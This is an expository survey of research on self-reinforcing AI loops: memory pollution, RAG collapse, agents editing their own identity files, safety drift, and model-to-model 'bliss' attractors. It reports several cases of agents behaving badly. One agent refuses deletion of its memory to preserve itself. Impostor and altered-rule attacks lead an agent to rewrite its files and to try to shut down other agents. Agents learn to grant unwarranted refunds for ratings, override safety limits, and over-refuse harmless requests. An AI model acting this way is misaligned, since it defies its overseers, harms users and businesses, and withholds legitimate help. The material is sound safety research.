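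In *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave a model a store of ten records about one invented company figure. At each of 150 steps, the model read eight records chosen at random and answered a question about the figure, and the software added its answer to the store. Of the 220 runs that started with nine false records, 173 ended mostly false, 39 ended mostly true and only eight finished in between, so the average share of false records describes very few of the runs.

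The models became more likely to give the false answer as they saw more false records. To check whether this effect mattered, Chen and colleagues simulated a reader that gave false answers at a constant rate, whatever it retrieved. At a rate of 30%, 113 of 300 runs ended in the middle range that the real models mostly avoided.

Filtering by agreement can make a store of past outputs worse. When Chen and colleagues admitted only answers that matched the majority, false records reached 99.3% of the store with every model, because the filter rejected the corrections. These figures are for records retrieved at random. When the software retrieved records using embeddings instead, the proportion of runs that ended with mostly false records fell by 50 percentage points for stores that started with one false record in ten.

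### RAG Collapse

The same loop can run through the web if people publish a model's answers and the model later finds them in a search. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system searches for documents and adds them to the context before the model answers. In *RAG Collapse* (August 2026), Druck and Smith simulated this loop with 1,019 questions, using web pages cited by ChatGPT or Google as the original documents.

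In each round, a model wrote ten answers based on the retrieved documents, then expanded one or all of the answers into articles, which became available in the next round. In one design, about half the rounds would be enough to replace every original document, while another design kept the originals in a searchable pool.

For questions that compare named things, such as restaurants, Druck and Smith counted a set of ten answers as collapsed if all ten named the same things. For other questions, they counted a set as collapsed if every sampled pair of answers were paraphrases. The table shows how often GPT-5.2 Chat's answers had collapsed by the last round.

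| What happens to the documents | Rounds | Named things | Other questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's articles replace all of them | 10 | 88% | 91% |
| One article replaces one document each round | 20 | 88% | 95% |
| One article joins a searchable pool each round | 30 | 77% | 75% |

At the start, 2% to 3% of the questions about named things had collapsed, compared with 21% to 32% of the other questions. Of all 1,528 simulations, some of which also used Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, 80% ended in collapse. Control runs with no added articles did not collapse.

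One question was about the best streamers on the video site Twitch. After five rounds, every streamer appeared in either all ten answers or none. Nine repeats of the simulation ended with different sets of names, so the loop reliably reduced variety, but chance affected which names remained.

The models also relied heavily on their own articles. In the second round, GPT-5.2 Chat cited 39% of them, compared with 9% of the original documents that a detector classed as AI-written and 7% of those it classed as human-written. A large gap remained among documents with top scores for relevance, organisation and directness. Druck and Smith suggest that models prefer their own answers, but they didn't test articles that another model had written in the same way, so the result could also reflect a preference for articles that answer the exact question asked.

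### Accuracy and outside documents

Less variety doesn't necessarily mean less accuracy. Druck and Smith avoided questions with one correct answer and did not measure accuracy. Yu, Kim and Kim (2026) measured accuracy on 1,000 questions with known answers in *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*. They started with ten web documents per question and added one AI-written document in each of 20 rounds.

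| AI-written share of the pool | Share of the top ten results | Answer accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 68.2% |
| 33% | 43% | 69.5% |
| 50% | 68% | 69.1% |
| 67% | 81% | 67.7% |

These results come from BM25, a standard method that ranks documents by keywords. Accuracy hardly changed even when AI-written documents dominated the search results. But the software generated those documents from the original web pages, not from the previous round's answers, so errors could not build up from round to round. When Yu and colleagues instead added documents with deliberately altered facts, accuracy fell to 65.6%.

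In Druck and Smith's simulations, keeping some outside documents only modestly slowed the loss of variety. When one article came from the model and 80% to 90% of the documents were originals, 23% of the questions about named things had collapsed by the second round, compared with 29% when the model's articles had replaced all the originals. Keeping all the originals in a searchable pool lowered the final collapse rate from 88% to 77%. Neither study added new human-written documents in later rounds, so they don't show how many would be needed to prevent collapse.

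## Do an agent's values change when it can rewrite its own memory?

An agent that imitates its past outputs can pick up habits as well as wrong answers. If offering refunds has earned it good ratings, it may start offering them to everyone, even though its weights and written rules stay the same. In several experiments, agents became less safe as they gained experience. But some models did not change, and in one test a character file that an agent had edited itself seemed to make agents safer. What an agent writes about itself is weak evidence of whether or how it has changed.

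### Three things to measure

Researchers use "values" for what an agent's identity file says, how the agent behaves in ordinary tasks, and whether it acts safely, for example by refusing harmful requests and protecting private information. Each can change without the others. Suppose a shop's service agent has an identity file that tells it to check every refund against the shop's policy. The agent might delete that instruction but still check refunds because its training makes it careful. It might also stop checking while the instruction is still in the file, because its stored records show that refunds lead to happy customers.

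*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) uses a working definition of an agent's values as all the influences that its provider's training and its owner's files and permissions have on its behaviour, with no claim about moral commitments. Under that definition, any edit to the instruction file changes the agent's values. In the more usual sense, a value is a disposition that holds across many situations, so an edit to the file is only a reason to check whether the agent's behaviour has changed.

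### Rules that agents add to their own files

*MicroVerse* measures only the text of each agent's identity file. It places 25 agents, all running on Claude Haiku 4.5, in a simulated desert with too little water for everyone. Each agent starts with a written character description and usually a short list of moral boundaries. The characters range from a teacher looking for her lost students to a raider who takes water at spearpoint. At every step, the agent sees both its fixed profile and its current one.

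Agents score each new memory from 1 to 10 for importance. When the total reaches a set threshold, the software prompts the agent with both profiles and its most important memories to decide whether it should change. The prompt includes a note that most reflections change nothing.

In nine runs of up to 300 steps, agents added 111 moral boundaries. The largest group, 27 of them, concerned self-deception. One agent, a cult leader, added "I will not use spiritual language to mask the will to power." In one run, a water trader revised his profile five times without completing a trade, and ended up describing himself as capable of self-deception. In six of the other runs, the same character died before he could reflect.

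A second experiment varied the threshold, with one run of 40 steps and 25 agents at each setting. Five agents revised their profiles at a threshold of 40, two at 80 and one at 150. The first revisions came later at higher thresholds, at steps 19, 27 and 35 on average. A low threshold gives agents more chances to revise in a short run, so these results mostly confirm that the mechanism works. Deaths also limited the chances to revise, since 15 agents died in the run with a threshold of 150.

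These results come from one model and a few runs with the same characters. The researchers chose the self-deception category after reading the additions, and nobody has independently checked how they sorted them. Simple counts can also mislead. In one run, the ruthless characters added nine more boundaries than they removed, but the net gain in rules that protect other people was only one.

The experiment also had no condition without assigned characters, so Claude Haiku 4.5 might write such rules in any setting. Its training to be helpful and honest may pull a ruthless profile back towards the model's own tendencies, as the Bayesian learners' languages moved towards their shared prior. Seeing the desert story and the two profiles side by side may also lead the model to write about moral growth, and models return to certain themes in free conversation too. The simulation records every action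 and lets agents break their own rules, but the researchers have not yet tested whether a new rule changed what an agent did next.

### Restoring the original file

*Layered Mutability* tests behaviour directly. In its first experiment, an agent running on gpt-4.1-mini has an identity file with instructions to be careful, thorough and open about uncertainty. The experimenter replaces these with instructions to give short, decisive answers with few caveats. The agent then receives five messages from a user who wants fast, confident advice, and it chooses what to store in memory. The experimenter then restores the original file but leaves the memory unchanged.

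A second model scored the agent's answers to five workplace problems, such as a suspicious payment, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Condition | File in use | Memory | Decisive style | Match with file in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Careful | None | 2.0 | 7.0 |
| File edited | Decisive | None | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| File edited, memory added | Decisive | Yes | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| File restored, memory kept | Careful | Yes | 5.4 | 3.6 |

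Sixty-eight percent of the change in style remained, calculated as (5.4 − 2.0) / (7.0 − 2.0). On separate scores for thoroughness and awareness of uncertainty, 94% of the change remained.

One of the five messages asked the agent to remember that speed mattered more to this team than completeness. If the agent later gives short answers, it may just be following that stored request, and the edited file may have had no lasting effect. A fair test would need to compare this agent with one that received the same messages but kept the careful file throughout.

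The experimenter also restored only the identity file and left the memory in place. Clearing the memory as well would have given the model exactly the same input as before the edit, so its behaviour would have returned to normal, apart from random sampling. The experiment therefore shows that memory can affect behaviour even when it conflicts with the identity file. This matters to anyone who tries to reset an agent by restoring that file, which is the easiest part of the agent's state to read.

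A later repetition used gpt-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, with ten security problems and three runs of each. It measured the distance between each answer's embedding and that of the control agent's answer to the same problem, rather than using a judge. The memory was now a fixed set of 50 short technical questions and answers, none of which asked for brevity.

| Condition | gpt-4o-mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
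|---|---|---|
| File edited | 0.153 | 0.130 |
| File edited, memory added | 0.196 | 0.184 |
| File restored, memory kept | 0.149 | 0.145 |

After restoration, an average of 78% of the distance remained with gpt-4o-mini and 80% with Claude. But in the last condition, the model read only the original file and 50 unrelated questions and answers. This text would have been the same if nobody had edited the file, so the remaining distance must come from the memory text or from chance.

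The style of the memory is a likely cause. With the original file, gpt-4o-mini's answers averaged 1,580 characters without memory and 575 with the 50 short examples. Agents tend to copy stored outputs when a new task resembles an old one, and here the model may have copied only the length.

The repetition also doesn't measure how often two undisturbed runs from the same start end differently through random sampling alone (the sampling floor). It compares the control answers only with themselves, so the distance is zero. The paper lists a general effect of changing the context as another possible explanation, and its planned follow-up adds a condition with filler text as long as the memory.

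### Memory edits in the field

Agents in real use have messier histories. Shapira and colleagues gave OpenClaw agents email accounts, a chat server and permission to edit all of their own files, including the instructions that the software loads at every turn. For two weeks, twenty researchers worked with the agents or tried to manipulate them.

*How Three Bots Built Their Inner Lives* (2026), an online record from Agents of Chaos, covers three of the agents over 22 days. It lists 335 sessions and 707 edits to text files. Only 71 of the edits changed the main long-term memory file. Many of the others were to daily logs, task lists and essays, so the total is weak evidence about the agents' character. People also started most of what the agents did, which makes this a very open loop.

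A researcher who had made Ash, an agent running on Kimi K2.5, apologise for a real breach of privacy demanded that it delete its whole memory file. Ash removed names from the file and at first offered to delete it, but then refused, saying it would no longer exist as a coherent agent. In another case, an impostor using the name of Ash's owner contacted it in a new private channel, and Ash overwrote its memory and character files and renamed itself Amber. The cases aren't fully comparable, because Ash thought the second request came from its owner. Still, what Ash said about its continuity in the first case would have been a poor guide to how it treated the same file in the second.

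The record includes three copies of the memory file, one from a week before the impostor's attack and two made ten minutes apart during it. In the last copy, the agent is still called Amber. It got its old name back in a later session, but Agents of Chaos found no full rewrite of the memory file in that session, so it is unclear how much of the impostor's text remained.

Behaviour can also change while the agent's own files stay the same. The agent Ash and a researcher had written rules for the chat server, and Ash had stored a link to them in its memory. The researcher later changed the linked document, which a check for changes to Ash's memory file would not have detected. Ash followed the new rules, tried to shut down other agents and removed people from the server.

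The project's overview, also titled *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, 2026), lists six cases in which agents acted well. In one, the agent Ash rejected more than 14 kinds of hidden instruction. All the agents worked among people who were testing them, so we can't tell from the record how much an agent would change without that pressure.

### Experience that weakens refusals

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) measured a coding agent's safety before and after ordinary work. The agent, running on Qwen3-Coder-480B, spent three rounds on standard programming tasks and wrote down strategies from its attempts. The researchers then asked it for harmful code, with and without these strategies in its context.

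Without the strategies, the agent refused 99.4% of the requests, and 0.6% of the attacks succeeded. With them, it refused 54.4%, and 20.6% of the attacks succeeded. It neither refused nor fully complied with the remaining 25%.

The drop is striking because the programming tasks were harmless. But the researchers report no test with unrelated text of the same length, so this comparison has the same weakness as the one in *Layered Mutability*. A context full of advice on solving problems may lead a model to treat any request as a problem to solve.

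When the prompt told the agent to treat its memories as references and make its own decisions, refusals rose to 66.9% and successful attacks fell to 13.1%. The stored strategies were the same, so their effect depends partly on how the prompt presents them.

### Repeating whatever earned good feedback

Shao and colleagues also found that agents repeat actions that earned good feedback, even when those actions are wrong for a new case. This resembles reward hacking in self-refinement, with users' ratings in place of a judge's score. The researchers wrote 40 short histories in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, and followed each with a new request. Leading models followed the rewarded pattern against the interests of the user or the business in more than 60% of cases. Without the histories, no model gave an unsafe answer. When a user had a gunshot wound, one model with a history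 offered reassurance and suggested deep breaths.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), some of whom worked on the original test, repeated it on eleven models in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*. They used ten cases in each field, and another model judged whether the answers were unsafe. The table gives the average share of unsafe answers across the models.

| Field | No history | With history | With history and a safety reminder |
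|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 48% | 81% | 54% |
| Customer service | 1% | 89% | 80% |
| Medicine | 0% | 64% | 55% |
| Finance | 1% | 32% | 24% |

In sales, the models gave unsafe answers in about half the cases even without a history, so experience explains only part of the final share of unsafe answers. The reminder helped on average, but the unsafe share in sales rose by 20 points for two models. That increase is only two cases per model, so it could be chance.

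Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no unsafe answers in any of the 40 cases, with or without a history, although an earlier Claude model was among those affected in the first study. That result is still consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 7%. In a separate test of tools that agents had written themselves, Claude Sonnet 4.5 reused tools unsafely in 40% of cases. GPT-5.2 showed no change in finance, but in customer service its rate of unsafe answers rose from 0% to 100%.

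Because the researchers wrote these histories, the tests measure how strongly models follow a misleading record but not how often an agent would build up such a record by itself.

### Sudden and gradual change

In a longer experiment, Shao and colleagues let the record grow naturally. A customer service agent running on Qwen2.5-72B dealt with simulated users for 100 rounds, and the researchers gave it ten test requests every ten rounds. Its safety was stable at first but collapsed by round 60. Between rounds 50 and 60, the agent granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It then began to treat refunds as a way to earn high ratings.

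By contrast, the researchers found that safety declined gradually over 200 steps in models that trained on self-generated data. One likely reason for the difference is that a training step changes the weights only slightly, whereas a stored record enters the context in full, and the software may retrieve it for every similar request. Each new refund that earns a good rating adds another record in favour of refunds.

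The sudden change was seen in only one agent, with only ten test requests at each point, so other agents might change more slowly. But it shows a weakness of occasional safety checks, since a check at round 50 would have given no warning of what the agent would do ten rounds later. Most of the other experiments compare agents only before and after, so they can't show whether the change was sudden or gradual.

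### Updates that help in one task and harm in another

*SEABENCH* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) presents 48 sequences of tasks for a personal assistant with access to a fictional user's emails, calendar, finances and health records. In the first half of each sequence, the agent could update its operating instructions, its memory or its reusable tools, depending on the test. The researchers then switched off updating and compared the agent on new tasks with a copy that had never updated anything. They tested Kimi K2.5, Grok 4.3 and GPT 5.6 Luna.

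The updated agents failed 316 of 720 safety tests (44%). The unchanged copies failed none, because an automated search had rewritten the tasks to find cases in which only the updated agent failed. Across all 3,435 attempts in the search, the updated agents failed 32% of the time and the unchanged copies 24%. This 8-point gap is a better estimate of the effect, although searching for such cases may still have inflated it.

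In the 720 selected tests, agents that updated their tools failed most often (56%), followed by those that updated their instructions (39%) or memory (37%). One agent wrote a tool that removed private details only on request, when it should have removed them by default. Updated instructions often caused failures because a rule meant for one task was written with the word "always". Memories often left out when or where their information applied, as the written lessons about heating and cooling did.

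The agents received feedback on whether they had completed a task but not on whether they had acted safely, so an update that improved completion and weakened safety would have looked like a pure gain. Kimi K2.5's written reasoning also changed. Another model, which could not see the results, judged that the updated agents overrode a safety limit in 39% of their reasoning records, compared with 21% for the unchanged copies.

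### Edits that made agents safer

Self-editing does not always reduce safety. Liu and colleagues let OpenClaw agents use Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, for 48 hours. Less capable models rarely changed their SOUL.md files, while MiniMax-M2.1 edited its own often. Agents whose files put security first mostly left them unchanged.

The researchers then gave four models, including MiniMax-M2.1, a file that MiniMax-M2.1 had edited. They tested each model with 30 web pages containing hidden instructions meant to mislead it. Across all four models, successful attacks fell from 35 to 24 out of 120. Every model improved. Qwen3-32B had the largest drop, from 16 to 10, while two of the models had only one fewer successful attack each.

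The agents may have improved because of what they read, since 34 of the 100 most popular posts on Moltbook discussed safety. A forum with different advice might have made them less safe. The test also covers only one edited file and one kind of attack, and three of the four models read a file that another model had written.

### From changed text to changed values

If an agent adds a rule against deceiving itself, its values have changed in the usual sense only if the rule affects what it does, including in situations unlike the one that led to the rule. *MicroVerse* includes the text of such a rule but does not test its effects. In the Moltbook experiment, researchers gave the edited file to other models and measured how those models behaved. Das and colleagues tracked agents' own updates through later tasks and found that some rules an agent had written for one task changed what it did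 in others.

An unchanged identity file is also weak evidence that an agent's behaviour has stayed the same. The service agent's habit of giving refunds came from its records of past cases, and Ash's new rules came from a document outside its own files. A developer who wants to know whether an agent has changed therefore has to test its behaviour with all its current memory in place.

The model's weights stay fixed in these loops, so one could fairly say that its values never change and that it has only read something that makes it act differently. But users of an agent that always runs with its memory deal with the model and its stored text together, so the change in behavior still affects them.

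People want some of this change. The user in *Layered Mutability* asked for shorter answers, and the updates in *SEABENCH* raised task completion in the later tests from 35.7% to 47.2%. An agent that never changed would learn nothing, so the amount of change can't be the measure of harm. But the agents didn't have to fail on safety in order to learn, because Das and colleagues made sure that an agent could complete every safety test without breaking its safety rules.

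People may also disagree about what an agent should learn. Customers who give high ratings for refunds want more refunds, but the shop has to pay. The service agent is improving if we judge it by the customers' ratings, but it has drifted from the shop's policy.

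## What does a model settle into when it keeps reading its own conversation?

When two copies of a model talk to each other without a task, they usually settle into one kind of message, such as expressions of spiritual joy, single emojis or repeated goodbyes. The kind depends on the model. In conversations with a task, drift may level off, but the main experiment supporting this is too short to establish it. Chance also has a large effect on where a single run ends.

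In the usual set-up, software gives both copies the same short instruction and passes each copy's messages to the other. Each copy reads the whole transcript so far, which makes this a closed loop under the append rule. The messages can still settle into one kind, even though the growing transcript can't repeat.

### "Spiritual bliss"

Anthropic described the best-known case in May 2025 in the system card (a developer's published report on a model's tests) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Researchers had two copies of Claude Opus 4 talk to each other, with instructions such as "You have complete freedom". In 90% to 100% of conversations, the copies soon began to discuss consciousness or their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely, and by turn 30 most were writing about cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit words, emojis or blank space to represent silence.

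In 200 conversations of 30 turns, the word "consciousness" appeared in every transcript, 96 times on average. Some other averages are misleading. For example, a spiral emoji averaged 15 uses per conversation, but 2,725 of the about 3,000 total uses came from a single conversation.

The same state appeared in automated safety tests, in which Claude had a specific task or role, sometimes a harmful one. About 13% of these conversations reached the state within 50 turns. This is better evidence of an attractor than the free conversations, because the tests had many different starting points.

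When the copies could end the conversation, they did after about seven turns. By then they had usually discussed consciousness and thanked each other, but had not reached the spiritual stage. The final state therefore depends partly on software that keeps prompting the copies for messages after they would have stopped.

Later Claude models end differently. For the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic ran 200 conversations of 30 turns with each of several models:

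| Model | End state | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Spiritual bliss | 32% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Single emojis | 66% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Single emojis | 57% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Circular talk about being unable to finish | 55% |

Bliss disappeared from the 4.5 generation onwards. Consciousness was the main topic in 72% of Claude Sonnet 4's conversations but in fewer than 5% of those by Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. Some pairs invented a small task, such as writing a sonnet together, but drifted away from it within a few turns. They then tried to end the conversation or repeated themselves.

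A user who adds almost nothing has a similar effect. When a tester sent Mythos Preview the word "hi" over and over, the model spent about seven turns working out what was happening. It then wrote playful replies for 50 to 100 turns, often as a long serial story, before the replies shrank to one or two emojis or a "hi".

### Which other models reach it?

*Worldviews in Large Language Models* (Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen, 2026) tested seven models from six companies. Each 60-message conversation opened with "Hello!" and came with an instruction to explore any topic freely. Claude Sonnet 4.5 read the transcripts in overlapping stretches of 14 messages and assigned each stretch to one of six ordered phases. The last two phases, spiritual or meditative convergence and "symbolic compression", counted as bliss.

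Qwen3 235B, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually reached bliss in the first half of the conversation and stayed there. Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.3 and GPT-4.1 nano mostly did not. In the main comparison, which left out Haiku, 21 of the 30 conversations reached bliss. Only 20 of the 30 conversations were with the four models that usually reached it, so at least one with Grok or GPT-4.1 nano did too.

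The result for Claude Sonnet 4.5 conflicts with Anthropic's finding that bliss had disappeared by that generation, but the two studies used different instructions and defined bliss differently. Anthropic's category covered capitalised affirmations, infinity symbols and celebratory emojis, whereas Lopez-Sola and colleagues also counted calmer meditative language. Their judge had to choose from a list of phases, the last of which was bliss, so it may have labelled other short, repetitive endings as bliss.

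Lopez-Sola and colleagues then tested whether a finished conversation changed what the model did next. Five models had often answered harmful scientific requests. With the transcript in context, all five gave safe answers more often, although GPT-4.1 nano barely improved. The gain was larger after conversations that ended in bliss, but those came mostly from different models than the other conversations, so the researchers do not attribute the gain to bliss itself. A conversation about arithmetic also made DeepSeek safer. Grok became more cautious in general and refused about six times as many harmless requests as before.

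### Conversations with an assigned topic

In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had two copies of one model, or two different models, debate each of 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, with one side in favour and the other against. They turned every message into an embedding and subtracted the average for its topic, so that the remaining differences would reflect how a model debated more than what the debate was about.

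Debates between copies of the same model began in a shared region and then moved apart, with each model ending in its own area. Ko and Geiping measured this by taking the average squared distance between a model's final messages and those of its nearest neighbour, then dividing it by the spread of that model's own final messages. They treat any score above 1 as a sign of separation, and the eight scores ranged from 1.50 to 4.08.

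This test is too easy to pass. The average squared distance between messages in two groups equals the spread of the first group, plus the spread of the second, plus the squared distance between their centres. The score is therefore above 1 whenever the neighbour's messages vary. Two models with identical distributions of final messages would score 2, and four of the eight models scored below 2.

Other results are better evidence that the areas are real. Selected debates returned to similar areas when Ko and Geiping repeated them with three random seeds, and models still moved apart when neither copy had a side to defend. A judge model also found differences in style. It scored Claude Haiku 4.5 at 0.33 for commenting on the conversation itself, against 0.12 for the next highest model. Similarly, when Anthropic ran conversations without a task, Haiku's main topic in half of them was the conversation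 itself.

Ko and Geiping found that when two different models debated, their final messages were on average 24% closer together than when each debated its own copy. They also measured how far each model moved towards its partner, on a scale where 0 means the model ended where it does with its own copy and 1 means it moved the full distance towards its partner's usual ending. Claude Haiku averaged 0.27 and GPT-4.1 nano averaged 0.67.

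Chance could produce part of this movement. If a model's debate with its own copy happened to end in an unusual place, a more typical ending in the mixed debate would look like movement towards the partner. A second debate between the same copies is the natural baseline for measuring this chance variation. However, the judge's scores suggest that the partner also had some influence, because other models commented on the conversation more when they debated Claude Haiku.

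### Why do conversations end up there?

One explanation is that small tendencies accumulate. Astral Codex Ten's *The Claude Bliss Attractor* (June 2025) suggests that training Claude to be friendly, compassionate and curious made it "kind of a hippie", with a slight bias towards talking about consciousness. When copies of Claude talk to each other, each responds to text that already has this bias and adds a little more. Jake Eaton, who interviewed Bowman and Fish in *Claude Finds God* (2025), also described the process as a feedback loop.

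A simple model shows how much a small bias can matter. Suppose each message keeps 95% of the previous message's spiritual tone, on a scale from 0 to 1, and adds 0.02 of its own:

x(t+1) = 0.95 x(t) + 0.02

From a neutral start, the tone reaches 0.12 after seven messages and 0.31 after 30. It approaches a limit of 0.4, which is 20 times the bias in a single message. A user who keeps returning to practical matters would reduce how much of the tone carries over from one message to the next. If only half carried over, the tone would level off at 0.04.

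This explanation fits the fact that different models' conversations end differently, and that Claude's endings changed as its training changed. But almost any ending could be attributed to some small bias after the fact. A stronger test would be to measure a model's tendencies in its first few messages and use them to predict how its long conversations end.

Ko and Geiping found that when the copies had no side to defend, their opinions on the topics settled at levels that differed between models and did not become steadily more extreme. Feedback may therefore strengthen some habits of style without strengthening every opinion.

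Lopez-Sola and colleagues suggest that bliss comes from the dynamics of dialogue itself rather than from any particular model. They found it in models from four companies, which supports this, but three of the seven models they tested mostly didn't reach it. The models may also share training data, including text that other models wrote, which could explain why several of them behave alike.

### Does drift level off during a task?

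In most working conversations there is a goal to drift away from. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, argue that such drift levels off. They measured it by comparing a model's probabilities for the next token with those of a reference model, GPT-4.1, which read the same conversation and the original goal. If q(y) is the tested model's probability for token y and p(y) is the reference model's, the difference is

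D = sum over y of q(y) ln(q(y) / p(y))

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two models give the same probabilities. If the tested model assigns probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 to two possible tokens, and the reference assigns 0.5 to each, D is about 0.37.

They describe how the divergence changes from turn to turn with the formula

D(t+1) = D(t) + g(D(t)) + η(t) − δ(t)

Here g is the systematic change, η is random noise that never exceeds a limit ε, and δ is the effect of a reminder. If g pulls the divergence back towards a level D*, this is the noise model with a pull. Dongre and colleagues derive the bound

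|D(t) − D*| ≤ λ^t |D(0) − D*| + (ε − δ̄) / (1 − λ)

where δ̄ is the average strength of the reminders and λ, between 0 and 1, is the share of a deviation that remains after each turn. The bound follows from assuming that λ is below 1, so it can't show that real conversations have such a pull. It also fails for strong reminders. If δ̄ is larger than ε, the last term is negative, and the bound eventually requires a distance below zero.

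In one experiment, models repeatedly rewrote a passage as three formal bullet points over eight turns, while the user pushed increasingly for a chattier style. In the other, models played customers in the simulated shops and airlines of τ-bench, with reminders of the customer's goal at turns 4 and 7. Divergence rose and fell in both experiments but did not keep growing.

Reminders reduced the average divergence on τ-bench by 6% to 12%. They had a larger effect on scores from a judge model, which rated from 1 to 5 how well each reply fitted the customer's goal and character. Llama 3.1 70B's score rose from 2.7 to 3.4, and the other two models' scores rose from 2.8–2.9 to 3.3–3.4. In some runs, divergence began to rise again after a reminder.

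### Could the formula have failed?

To test for a pull, Dongre and colleagues fitted a straight line to the change in divergence at each turn:

D(t+1) − D(t) = a + b D(t)

They take a negative slope b as evidence of a restoring force and estimate the level it pulls toward as −a/b. The share of a deviation that carries over to the next turn is 1 + b, which is λ in their bound. The table shows their results for the rewriting task.

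| Model | Reminders | Slope b | Share carried over | Estimated level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | No | −0.96 | 0.04 | 1.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | Yes | −1.25 | −0.25 | 0.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | No | −1.05 | −0.05 | 14.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Yes | −1.01 | −0.01 | 15.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | No | −1.43 | −0.43 | 20.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Yes | −2.44 | −1.44 | 17.6 |

A slope of −1 means the next value doesn't depend on the current one. Independent random numbers would give this slope, because a high number is usually followed by a lower one. Most of the slopes are close to −1, so the data look more like independent measurements around an average than a state that drifts and is gradually pulled back.

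The bound requires a share between 0 and 1. Only the first row meets this requirement, and it compares the reference model with itself. For the last row, the fitted formula predicts that deviations change sign and grow by 44% every turn, so divergence would increase without limit. The estimated level for Llama 3.1 70B also rose with reminders, although the paper describes a consistent downward shift.

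An eight-turn run has only seven changes to fit. Over so few steps, even a random walk with no pull would usually give a negative slope, because the highest values in a short run tend to be followed by lower ones.

Divergence didn't show the rapid, sustained growth that would have counted against the claim, but the runs were too short to rule out slow drift. The eight values for Llama 3.1 70B vary by about 4.3 around their average, so a steady rise of 0.5 per turn would be smaller than the standard error of a fitted trend. Over 100 turns, that rise would add 50. A stronger test would start conversations at very different levels of divergence and check whether they approach the same level, as Yang and colleagues did with the accuracy of first answers.

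Even a constant divergence would not prove that the model was keeping to its goal, because GPT-4.1 reads the same conversation, which could make both models drift in the same way. This was not a problem in the published example, where GPT-4.1 kept to the rules throughout. Dongre and colleagues present their formula as a way to interpret the results, not as a universal law, which is a fairer description than the paper's title gives.

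### How easily does a settled loop move?

Kaplanski tested stability by inserting text into a running loop and checking whether this changed where the loop ended. In the main experiment, gpt-4o-mini continued a text for 30 steps under the append rule, with a 12,000-character memory. Kaplanski embedded the last 4,000 characters and clustered the embeddings. Two runs counted as ending in different places if they finished in different clusters.

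Pairs of undisturbed runs from the same starting text ended in different clusters about 35% of the time. This is the baseline difference due to sampling alone for that loop and clustering method, and finer clusters would raise it. If runs ended at random in 12 equally common clusters, two runs would differ 92% of the time, so the starting text still had a strong influence after 30 steps.

Anthropic's conversations without a task allow a similar rough estimate. If 55% of Mythos Preview's conversations end in one way, two picked at random must end differently at least 49.5% of the time. Some of that variation comes from the different wordings of the opening instruction. Still, two of a model's conversations can easily end differently even when one ending is clearly the most common.

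In Kaplanski's experiment, inserting text raised the rate of different endings to at most about 67%. Undisturbed pairs also ended differently about 35% of the time, so the insertion added at most about 32 percentage points.

A different ending doesn't show that the insertion had a lasting effect, since a run may leave its cluster and come back. Kaplanski therefore counted runs that left their cluster when the text arrived and were still outside it at the end:

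| Memory | Size of insertion | Lasting displacement |
|---|---|---|
| Last 12,000 characters | 400 tokens | 36% |
| Full history | About 400 tokens | 50% |
| Full history | 1,500 tokens | 75% to 80% |

The jump from 36% to nearly 80% reflects both longer memory and larger insertions. At 400 tokens, keeping the full history raised the rate by only about 14 points. With the short memory, the inserted text dropped out of the model's context after 10 to 15 steps, so the model often finished the run without it. Kaplanski points out that a loop with such short memory will also soon lose a correction.

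Displaced runs did not always stay in the first cluster they moved to. With the short memory, only about 16% of all runs moved to a new cluster and ended in it, compared with about half with full history and 1,500 tokens. The loop can therefore leave its old pattern for good without settling into the one the inserted text first produced.

Kaplanski also ran dialogues between a curious user and a helpful assistant. With five tokens of neutral text inserted, 62% of runs ended differently, and longer insertions raised that share only slightly. This may mean that dialogue is fragile, but the same pattern would appear if random sampling alone made most dialogues end differently. Telling these explanations apart requires measuring how often dialogues end differently when no text is inserted.

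### Why replace loops look fragile

Loops that replaced their whole state seemed far easier to move than append loops. Nearly every insertion into them led to a different ending, whatever its size. This was mostly because Kaplanski replaced the model's output with the inserted text, which then became the whole next state, and the loop continued from there.

It is as if somebody replaced the agent's nightly note with one about another project. Even if the model followed its instructions perfectly, its next rewrite would be about that project, because it would have none of the original note to read.

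Kaplanski then let the model read the inserted text for one step but kept the model's own output as the next state. The rate of different endings fell by 60 to 80 percentage points in replace loops, to between 12% and 32%. It fell by only 14 to 34 points in the append loop, where the earlier text stays in the context either way.

With this fairer procedure, replace loops moved no more often than the append loop, and usually less often. That doesn't make the replace rule safer in general, because the model saw the inserted text only once in the replace loops, whereas an append loop can keep it in view for many steps. And if a bad summary or a faulty tool overwrites the state of a real replace loop, the original text is lost, as it was in the first version of the experiment.

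## What can keep a self-rewriting loop stable?

Developers can train a model to rewrite its own memory better, or they can test each new version and discard it unless it scores higher than the old one. Trained models have kept the facts needed to answer a question through about 700 overwrites. Testing keeps the recorded score from falling, but the actual quality can still fall. Both methods protect only what the reward or test measures, and that leaves out much of what an assistant's long-term notes are for.

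### Rewarding the final answer

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times and gets a score, called a reward, for each attempt. Training then adjusts the weights to make outputs like those in the higher-scoring attempts more likely. After training, the weights are fixed again, and the model runs in the same kind of loop as before but is better at rewriting.

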